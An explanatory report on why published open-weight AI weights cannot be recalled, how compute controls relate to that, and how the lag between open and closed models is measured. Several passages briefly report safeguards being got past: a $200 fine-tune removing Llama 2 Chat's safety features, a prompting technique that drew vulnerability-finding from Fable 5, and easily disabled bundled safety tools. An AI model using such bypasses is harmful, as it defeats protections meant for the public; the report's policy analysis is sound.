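# Open-weight AI models as a permanent capability floor that compute controls cannot lower

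## Open weights, compute control and the claim that links them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama series, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Compute control governs AI through the hardware it needs, by limiting chip exports, checking who rents chips from cloud firms and requiring reports of very large training runs. The claim that links the two is that each release of a capable open-weight model sets a floor, a minimum level of capability that stays available to everyone and that compute control cannot lower. Once the weights are public, people in many countries hold copies, and no later rule about chips or cloud services takes those copies back.

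### Weights, and who holds them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets them by running the model on many examples and adjusting the numbers a little each time, until the outputs improve. The finished weights encode what the model has learned, according to a 2024 report on open weights that NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, wrote under a presidential order.

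The result is a file, and not an especially large one. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at its original precision, an amount that fits on an external hard drive.

The developer of a hosted model keeps the file. Users send requests over a network, through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), and receive only the answers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, cap it, spot unusual activity, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

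People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild and change it, under a licence that allows both, whereas most developers of "open" AI models publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, lists seven levels of access, from least to most open: no access for outsiders; access through an app; access through an API; access through an API that also allows some further training; downloadable weights; weights, data and code under a restrictive licence; and weights, data and code with no restrictions on use.

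The weights alone are enough to run a model, alter it and pass it on. The missing data and code therefore matter much less here than they do to someone checking how the model was made, since nobody can reproduce it from scratch without them. For the same reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws its critical boundary at the point where weights become public. Licence terms make little difference either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

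### Training, fine-tuning and inference

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Developers use it for three different activities, and treating them as one causes much confusion about what chip rules can achieve.

Training, which produces the weights, takes an enormous amount of computation. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip of that period, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, and they assume that a training run achieves 30% of that in practice. These figures give a rough estimate of nearly 19 million chip-hours, or about 39 days on a cluster of 20,000 H100s. At their price of about $5.60 per chip-hour, the run would cost a little over $100 million.

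Fine-tuning trains existing weights further, typically on far less data than the original training, to change what the model is good at or how it behaves. It can be very cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used one chip and $200 to train away the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, an earlier Meta model, after which it answered most requests for harmful information. Larger models need more hardware to fine-tune. Solaiman and colleagues report that full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about the combined capacity of forty H100s. Some methods need less memory because they train only a small set of additional numbers and leave the original weights unchanged, but the resulting model sometimes performs worse.

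Inference is running the finished model to get outputs, and the compute it needs depends on how many people the model serves. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that a single copy of Llama 3.1 405B, with its weights rounded to a lower precision, runs on eight H100s, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices before servers and electricity. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. A service with millions of users needs thousands of chips in specialised data centres. According to Sastry and colleagues, inference accounts for the majority of AI compute, even though a training run uses far more compute than a single answer.

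So training a leading model took chips by the tens of thousands, while a single copy of a comparable model runs on eight.

### Why governments reach for the chips

Besides the people who build it, an AI model requires data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once somebody has published them, others can copy them at almost no cost, and the law has never been very effective at preventing this. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on four consequences of this difference. Their paper, written by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, remains the fullest statement of that case.

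Large collections of AI chips are detectable. In 2024 the biggest already drew dozens of megawatts and sat in buildings the size of several football fields, with large cooling systems and power lines. The chips are excludable because whoever possesses one can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and a chip busy with one job is not available for another. They are also easy to quantify because each has a known speed and memory, whereas there is no good unit for engineering talent. Very few firms design or make them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build.

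The same authors rate trained models low on detectability, low on quantifiability and medium on excludability, all properties on which chips do well. The medium rating is for models in general. A developer who keeps a model's weights on its own servers can exclude people from using them, but loses that ability by publishing them.

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments cannot rely only on regulating harmful use, as the law does with most products, partly because individual copies of a model run on so little compute that authorities would struggle to find them all, particularly if somebody has shared the weights online. They conclude that governments must also watch the development of models, where the compute is too large to hide. The difficulty of policing released copies was therefore one of the starting points of the case for compute control, which was never mainly a plan for recovering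 those copies.

In practice there are three main levers.

- Export limits stop or license the sale of advanced AI chips to particular countries, as the United States has done with China since October 2022.
- Customer checks, which banks know as "know your customer" rules, oblige cloud firms to establish who is renting large amounts of compute and to report it.
- Reporting thresholds oblige developers to notify the government of any training run above a set number of operations.

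All three are changing. The best-known threshold, 10^26 operations, came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues record. As of November 2026, US regulators had limited powers over cloud services hosted abroad, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*; the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to widen those powers, had passed the House of Representatives in January and was pending in the Senate.

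Export limits have grown. A rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 covers chips in data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The stated concern is training. The Associated Press, in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), described the rule as the latest step to limit China's ability to train its best models on US chips. Some proposals would also build controls into the chips themselves, such as a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. Sastry and colleagues call these proposals highly speculative.

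### The claim in three parts

The argument about the floor is really three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

1. Publication is permanent.
2. Published weights set a minimum capability that is open to anyone.
3. Compute control cannot lower that minimum.

The first is about copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Z.AI, one of the two organisations that wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models itself, so this description does not come only from outsiders. Whether release is permanent is still a factual question. It would not be permanent if the copies in circulation gradually disappeared, or if they depended on something that a developer or a website could withdraw.

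Permanence alone does not establish the second claim. Published models set a capability floor only if they are capable and people can run them. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026. It is harder to show that anyone can run them. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish releasing a model from making it accessible, and $200,000 worth of chips is a real obstacle for most individuals, though a trivial one for a company or a state. Renting chips by the hour lowers the obstacle without removing it. Tse and colleagues accordingly expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, who can pay for the compute and have the expertise to use it. "Open to anyone" therefore has to mean open to anyone with suitable hardware, and the number of people who have it depends on the model.

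On one reading, the third claim is nearly true by definition. If the floor is the highest capability that published weights make available, a rule about chips leaves it unchanged, because the rule doesn't remove the weights. People disagree about whether such a rule can stop those who hold the weights from using them. To do that, it would have to cover the handful of chips needed to run one copy, and existing controls apply to far larger quantities. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and about twenty other places access to more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals roughly 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It is more than ninety times what a copy of Llama 3.1 405B requires.

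Advocates of compute governance concede most of this. Sastry and colleagues write that it will be "less effective at governing small deployments, especially when model weights are readily available", which is a weaker claim than that compute controls cannot lower the floor. This leaves open whether a control on large deployments still reduces what users can do with a released model. The answer may differ between a model that fits on a laptop and one that fills a rack of servers.

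### Why compute control is not therefore pointless

The three claims do not show that compute controls are pointless, because they concern only models that have already been published, whose weights cannot be recalled. That conclusion would require at least two further premises, neither of which the claims support: that compute does not affect which models people will publish next, and that it does not affect how many copies of a published model someone can run.

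The first premise looks false. A release raises the floor only if the new model is better than everything already public, and such models have so far come from large training runs. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls every year as algorithms improve, while the compute needed to reach the frontier, the highest level of the day, keeps rising. Controls on large-scale compute therefore become less able to restrict existing capabilities but may still restrict new ones. If export limits delay the training run of a company that publishes its weights, the floor rises later, even though it never drops. This case is realistic, since Chinese developers are the main target of American export policy and, as Bengio and colleagues note, have become particularly important publishers of open weights.

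On the second premise, eight chips run one copy of the model. Anyone who wants to run thousands of copies at once needs a data centre or a large cloud account, which regulators can again detect and deny access to. Those two properties made compute attractive to regulators in the first place.

A person can believe that developers should be free to publish weights and still want controls on compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns in its subtitle that restricting access to models may undermine safety, but also recommends that governments fund pilot programmes for verification built into chips, as one layer among several.

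None of this shows that chip controls work. Smugglers get chips into China, Chinese companies rent access to chips they cannot buy, and the controls give China another reason to build its own chip industry. These objections are serious whether or not developers release model weights.

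## Why a published model cannot be recalled

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists the powers a host has over a model, of which the four most important here are revoking access, patching, monitoring and limiting use. Publication is irreversible in the sense that the developer loses these four powers over every downloaded copy and cannot regain them unless the holder agrees.

A developer loses control over each copy of the weights when someone downloads it. If the developer deleted the file before anyone had downloaded it, the release would be fully reversible. A developer that publishes weights and also sells access to the same model keeps all four powers over its own service, but they are much less useful because a customer it cuts off can download the weights and keep using the model.

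Developers of open-weight models can publish corrected versions, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they cannot guarantee users will adopt them. The host of a closed model, by contrast, can give every user a fix at once. Some people keep the old version of an open-weight model out of inertia, and companies that have built it into their products inherit its flaws. Anyone who wants the flaw has a reason to keep the old version. A technique that bypasses the safeguards of a downloaded copy will keep working on that copy indefinitely.

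Tse and colleagues survey partial substitutes for monitoring. A developer can give a model's outputs a watermark, a statistical pattern that shows which model wrote a text, or build a fingerprint into the weights so that altered versions remain traceable to the original. It can also look for abuse of similar hosted models and infer that people are doing the same with downloaded ones, or inspect publicly posted altered versions. Tse and colleagues concede that watermarks and fingerprints are harder to sustain once the weights are public, and that the indirect methods fall well short of direct monitoring. Even if all these methods worked well, they would only tell the developer about misuse, not give it a way to stop it. Developers can also ship safety tools alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls these trivial for users to disable.

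### Fable 5 and GLM-5.2

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two hosted versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were off worldwide by midnight,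 less than seven hours after the letter arrived, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposed the order.

The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and general access returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after an approval on 26 June.

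In the meantime, Anthropic used its ability to patch Fable 5. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that, by the company's own count, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, but Anthropic applied it to every user at the relaunch. Anthropic was also monitoring use, and from the start had required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate misuse.

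Z.ai, the Chinese developer that helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the directive. At first only subscribers to its coding plan had access, as Lambert (2026) records in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and pass them on. NewsX's *Z.ai Iaunches GLM 5.2* (2026) gives the same date. Commentators soon paired the launch with the directive, and Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, wrongly write that any business could download the model under a permissive licence from 13 June. Until the weights were released, GLM-5.2 was a hosted model like Fable 5, and Z.ai could have switched it off. After 16 June it could no longer do so for anyone who had downloaded the weights.

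The contrast arises because Z.ai released its weights, not because it is a Chinese company. Washington can give orders to Anthropic and not to Z.ai, but if Z.ai had kept its weights private, Beijing could presumably have shut the model down quickly. Once the weights were out, an order from Beijing could have made Z.ai delete its own files and close its service, but every downloaded copy would have kept working. The same is true of American open-weight models and orders from Washington.

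The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that a hosted model has none because there is no inventory to count or warehouse to inspect. This is true of blocking only foreign users, since a company that knows its users by email address cannot tell their nationality. But the company can still block everyone at the servers that run the model, as the events of that Friday evening showed. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can no longer cut off their access this way.

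The order may also have failed to block much of what it targeted. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. One of these models was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have had concerns beyond that report. But if the tests are right, anyone running Kimi's weights could have reproduced the disputed behaviour throughout the 18 days Fable 5 was unavailable.

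In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said that, taking the government's reasoning at face value, he could not see how it could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. A government that held this view would have to act before publication, because afterwards there would be nobody it could usefully send the letter to.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the shutdown showed foreign governments and businesses that they could lose access to American AI overnight. They cite a post in which Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its own customers to move towards open-weight models. These buyers want a model that its developer cannot withdraw, and that same property makes a dangerous model impossible to recall. Following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release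 Risk Management* lists five distinctive properties of downloadable models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to adapt and run them locally, the inability to rescind access and the inability to monitor use. The first three are reasons to want the weights, and all five follow from the user having a copy of the file.

### Why copies survive

The argument that a published model cannot be recalled has three premises: copies cost almost nothing to make, people hold them in many places under many governments, and any surviving copy can be used to replace the ones that were deleted.

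GLM-5.2, which at 753 billion weights is nearly twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B, takes up only about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Copying is exact, so a copy of a copy works as well as the original. Storing a model, unlike running it, requires no AI chips, so someone can keep one for years without being able to run it and without appearing in the records of any chip seller or cloud firm.

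Download counts support the second premise. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. This figure overstates the number of people who hold a copy, since one company's machines may download the same file many times. But a recall would probably fail even with far fewer holders. If only 1,000 people had the file, and each was 99% likely to delete it when asked, the probability that all of them would delete it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

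That calculation assumes that the holders act independently, but they often don't. Many users keep no lasting copy of a model and download it from the same website whenever they need it, so they all lose access if the website removes the file. Holders in one country who would obey the same law are also less independent than they look. A few copies on private drives in different countries therefore do more to make a model permanent than a very large number of downloads that all depend on one host.

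Weights differ most from chips on the third premise. If customs officers seize 99% of a shipment of smuggled chips, the recipients cannot multiply the 1% that gets through. But anyone who still has a model after an authority deletes 99% of its copies can upload the file, and the others can have it back within days. File-sharing systems such as BitTorrent make this easier because each person who downloads a file passes pieces of it on to others, and there is no central server to close.

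Still, the holder of the last copy has to be willing to share it, and other people have to find it. The three premises imply that a copy will exist somewhere and could spread again, but not that an ordinary person who wants the model can easily get it. How hard it is to get a withdrawn model is an empirical question, and several attempts to withdraw one provide some evidence.

### Releases that someone tried to undo

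The best-known attempt to recall a model involved LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama models. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta began offering it on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users soon put the weights on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, and on Hugging Face. CyberScoop found the model easily available through various torrents. Someone had also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add a torrent link there.

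Meta responded with copyright complaints. Vice reported that one user's repository (a project's page and files) had gone offline after a complaint that called it an unauthorised distribution of Meta's property. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about material that it said the site was hosting or helping people to download. Because Meta alleged that most of the copies infringed in the same way as the original, GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. A takedown on one large site can evidently remove a lot of material at once, but this one could not remove the torrents, which had been circulating for more than two weeks.

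*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would allow some mid-level models to be released as "gated downloads" for registered users, and says that monitoring and revocation remain possible where access is gated. Meta released LLaMA this way, approving applicants case by case, and the weights leaked about a week later. Vetting recipients gives the developer a list of names and perhaps someone to sue, but no way to revoke a file once it has been downloaded. The proposal would be stronger if it limited its claim about revocation to hosted access.

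Withdrawing a model faster does not seem to help much. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded the weights uploaded them again, including to Hugging Face, where the originals had been. A 70-billion-weight version, which the team had announced but not yet posted, never came out.

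Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, had been public for almost two years when the company Runway deleted the original repository from Hugging Face in August 2024. Other users put a mirror on the same site. For most people, the deletion seems to have meant only that programs that downloaded the model automatically stopped working until they found the new address and changed a line of code.

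All three models were famous and in demand. An obscure model with a few dozen downloads might well disappear for good if its developer removed it, but such a model is unlikely to add much to publicly available capability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removal by a dominant host, such as GitHub or Hugging Face, can be "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", but that motivated people can still obtain a copy if somebody has rehosted the model or stored it locally. This seems a fair judgement, but the effect is hard to quantify because none of the cases above includes a count of people who looked for the model and gave up.

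These cases also don't include a determined effort by the hosts to remove a model. With WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the developers withdrew their own pages and Hugging Face left the new copies up. With LLaMA, GitHub acted on the repositories that Meta complained about. The big hosts could go further by continually searching for re-uploaded files and removing them. People could evade an automatic search by altering the file slightly, but someone who only searched for the model by name would probably find nothing. Those who went elsewhere would have to trust a stranger's upload, unless they had a record of the original file to check it against.

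Such a campaign might greatly reduce the number of users. It would be much less effective against the people a government most wants to stop, because they have the strongest reasons to keep looking for a copy and need to find only one.

### What does decay

Models also become harder to use without anyone trying to suppress them. Convenient hosting tends to disappear first. Lambert, who writes about open models, tried GLM-5.2 through Fireworks, a paid hosting company, rather than on his own machine. The model has 753 billion weights, so hosting is the sensible choice for almost everyone. Hosting companies have little reason to keep serving a model once few customers want it, and when they stop, most of its remaining users lose practical access even though the weights remain public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* acknowledges that ending service can make a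 model much less accessible, but says that nothing reliably prevents people from using existing copies.

Software support can lapse too. A file of weights is useless without a program that carries out the arithmetic of that particular design. GLM-5.2, for instance, saves computation by having groups of four layers share one component, and a program must implement this sharing to run the model. Programmers eventually stop maintaining code for old designs, and new chips may not run old programs. But anyone can archive the old programs, so a skilled person can usually get an old model working again, though a casual user probably cannot.

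A model's weights contain no knowledge from after training ended, though users can partly make up for this by giving the model recent documents or connecting it to a search engine. How much the gap matters depends on the use. Knowledge of particular software flaws loses value as people fix them, but knowledge of chemistry hardly ages. The general skill of reading code and spotting mistakes, which was the issue with Fable 5, stays useful as long as new code contains mistakes.

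Finally, a model becomes less useful relative to newer ones. In early 2023, LLaMA beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on all twenty tasks in a comparison. By July, Meta had published Llama 2 for anyone to download. Hardly anybody today has a reason to look for the leaked LLaMA files, though they can still do exactly what they could in March 2023.

This last kind of decay, in which people lose interest and copies gradually vanish, is unlikely to reverse a release. People mostly abandon an open-weight model because a better one is free, and the better one then sets the floor. The copies most likely to disappear are therefore those whose loss would make the least difference. If developers stopped publishing altogether, the best models already in circulation would have no free successors, and the people who relied on them would have good reason to preserve their copies.

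## The public capability floor and how it is measured

Since nobody can take published weights back, the best open-weight model of any given day stays available on every later day. Let c(m) be the capability of a model m on some chosen scale. The public capability floor at date t is then

F(t) = the highest c(m) among all models m whose weights became public by date t.

F is a running maximum. New releases add models to the set and nothing removes them, so F never falls, and it rises only when a new model beats every earlier open-weight model. Scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show both cases. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, into one number. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2. GLM-5 from Z.ai came out two weeks later and scores 146.6, so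 it did not change the floor. Kimi K2.6 raised the floor to 151.6 in April.

Most open-weight releases, like GLM-5, do not beat every earlier open-weight model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) tracked 324 open-weight models up to June 2026 and found only 23 that did.

Capability can only be estimated, and a published estimate of the floor can fall from one edition to the next even when the floor itself has not. A running maximum tends to pick out models that got lucky on the tests. yaroslavvb had to exclude Solar Mini, an early 2024 model that scored above plainly stronger rivals on 2026 benchmarks. Testers also revise their scales. In October 2025, Epoch AI gave the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 a score of 139.6, and in May 2026 it gave the same weights 142.2.

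The floor is lower than the frontier, which is usually a hosted model. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The floor also differs from the capability of the models people typically use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million monthly downloads, scores 140.8, nearly 11 points below Kimi K2.6. The much stronger GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads within a month of its release in September 2026, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models. Popularity matters for estimating a model's total harm or benefit, but the best available open-weight model sets the floor however few people use it.

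### Floors for particular domains and users

A single capability score hides large differences between kinds of work. The newsletter Interconnects argues against averaging benchmarks because a model can match its rivals on average but be much worse on one test. It is therefore better to define a separate floor for each domain, and different models may set the floors for coding, cyberattack and biology.

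Open-weight models have caught up most in coding. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a company blog post, compared open and hosted models on 18 benchmark measures and found that the lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. The lag in biology is hard to estimate. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), scored whether the model answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were right. The test gives some evidence about the model's safeguards but doesn't measure how far it trails in biological skill.

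The floor also depends on the user's hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per weight, they fill 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100s, without leaving room for the model's working data. Someone with a single eight-H100 server can't load K3, or even GLM-5.2, at that precision, so their effective floor is the best open-weight model that fits.

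Renting access changes this a good deal. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the cost of a long simulated cyberattack that uses 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). At the developers' advertised prices, the attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Almost anyone can afford that. But the company hosting the model can monitor its customers and cut them off, so people who need secrecy have to find the chips themselves, which makes their capability floor lower than other people's.

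The skill a user needs is harder to measure. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, already published but not yet shipped to users, into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group could easily afford that. A novice with $1,000 might not be able to do the same, because someone has to set up the task and recognise when the result works. Models that carry out long tasks without help reduce the skill required, which brings the novice's capability floor closer to the expert's.

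Unlike F, an effective floor can fall if a hosting company drops a model or a user loses access to the chips. Chip controls can affect released models only by changing the effective floor.

### Turning the floor into a lag

Index points mean little to most people, so researchers usually convert the gap between floor and frontier into time. If the best open-weight model on a given day performs like the best hosted model of six months earlier, the lag on that day is six months.

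Epoch AI made this calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available that day.
2. Go back through the record of leading models to the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
3. Count the days since then, and average the counts over the whole period.

The word "significantly" in step 2 matters a lot because the scores depend on which benchmark results happen to exist, which makes them uncertain. To account for this, Epoch draws random samples from its full set of results and recalculates every model's score from each sample. Some results appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. Epoch compares the two models within the same sample so that an odd sample affects both alike. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of samples, Epoch counts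 it as having plausibly caught up.

Kimi K2.6's best estimate of 151.6 is higher than the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025, but lower than the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached on 18 November. On best estimates alone, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it came out on 20 April. But its uncertainty range overlaps heavily with Gemini 3 Pro's, so a rule that requires a match in only 5% of samples may treat the two as level, which would move the matching date later and shorten the lag.

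Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models is four months under the 5% rule, or six months if the open-weight model's best estimate must be strictly higher. The ECI gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

The 5% rule makes the lag look shorter when data on an open-weight model are poor. The less is known about the model, the more its score varies between samples and the more easily it wins one in twenty. That error is on the safe side for a defender who wants to know when an attacker might plausibly have a capability. Someone who wants a best guess of the lag should probably give more weight to the six-month figure.

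Other researchers measure the lag only on the day a model's weights are released. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available hosted model first had an equal or higher score, without a significance test. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

An open-weight model's lag is smallest on release day and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. If record-setting open-weight models arrive every two months and each is three months behind on arrival, the average lag over all days is four months. Epoch's daily average and Raschka's release-day figures can therefore differ by about a month even if Epoch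 and Raschka agree about the models.

### Timing each benchmark separately

An index requires somebody to decide how to combine benchmarks. An alternative is to measure the lag on each benchmark separately. This method sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first hosted model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each.

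This method, applied to 17 benchmarks and about 110 crossings in the first half of 2026, gave a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are kept secret. It requires judgement because few benchmarks include every important model, so the analyst must discard any crossing where an untested model would probably have crossed first. Lucky scores also affect the measured lag, and they favour hosted models if testers try more of those than open-weight ones.

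The difference between public and private benchmarks is the most important result because it bears on whether the shorter lags are real. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can get into the training data, and developers can tune a model until its score improves. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do more of this tuning, so it warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short.

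CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 allows a rough check. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and GPT-5.5 at 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. The gap may be smaller on the public test partly because scores bunch together near 100%, but comparing odds of success largely corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public test and 5 times on the private one. That difference looks like contamination of the public test, but the type of task must matter too, because the odds for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 were about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both tests. Even so, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated software benchmark of its own.

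### Government tests of open-weight models

CAISI combines its results with item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a one-half chance of solving it. The analysts choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results, which lets them compare models evaluated on partly different tests. On CAISI's charts, 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. By this method, GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI's April evaluation had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

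Britain's AISI tested the same two models only on cyberattack, in two ways. One used 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking apart compiled code. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

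AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. Combining both kinds of test, AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025.

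*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) links the larger gap on ranges to a suspicion that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than proprietary ones. This may be right, but AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

The table collects the lags for these two models, with the hosted model that each one matched.

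| Measurement | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index v4.1 (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) | 2.2 months (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months (Opus 4.6) | 5 months (Opus 4.5) |
| Cyber range (AISI) | just under 7 months (Opus 4.5) | over 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | about 6 months (GPT-5.2) | about 8 months |

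### Why the figures differ

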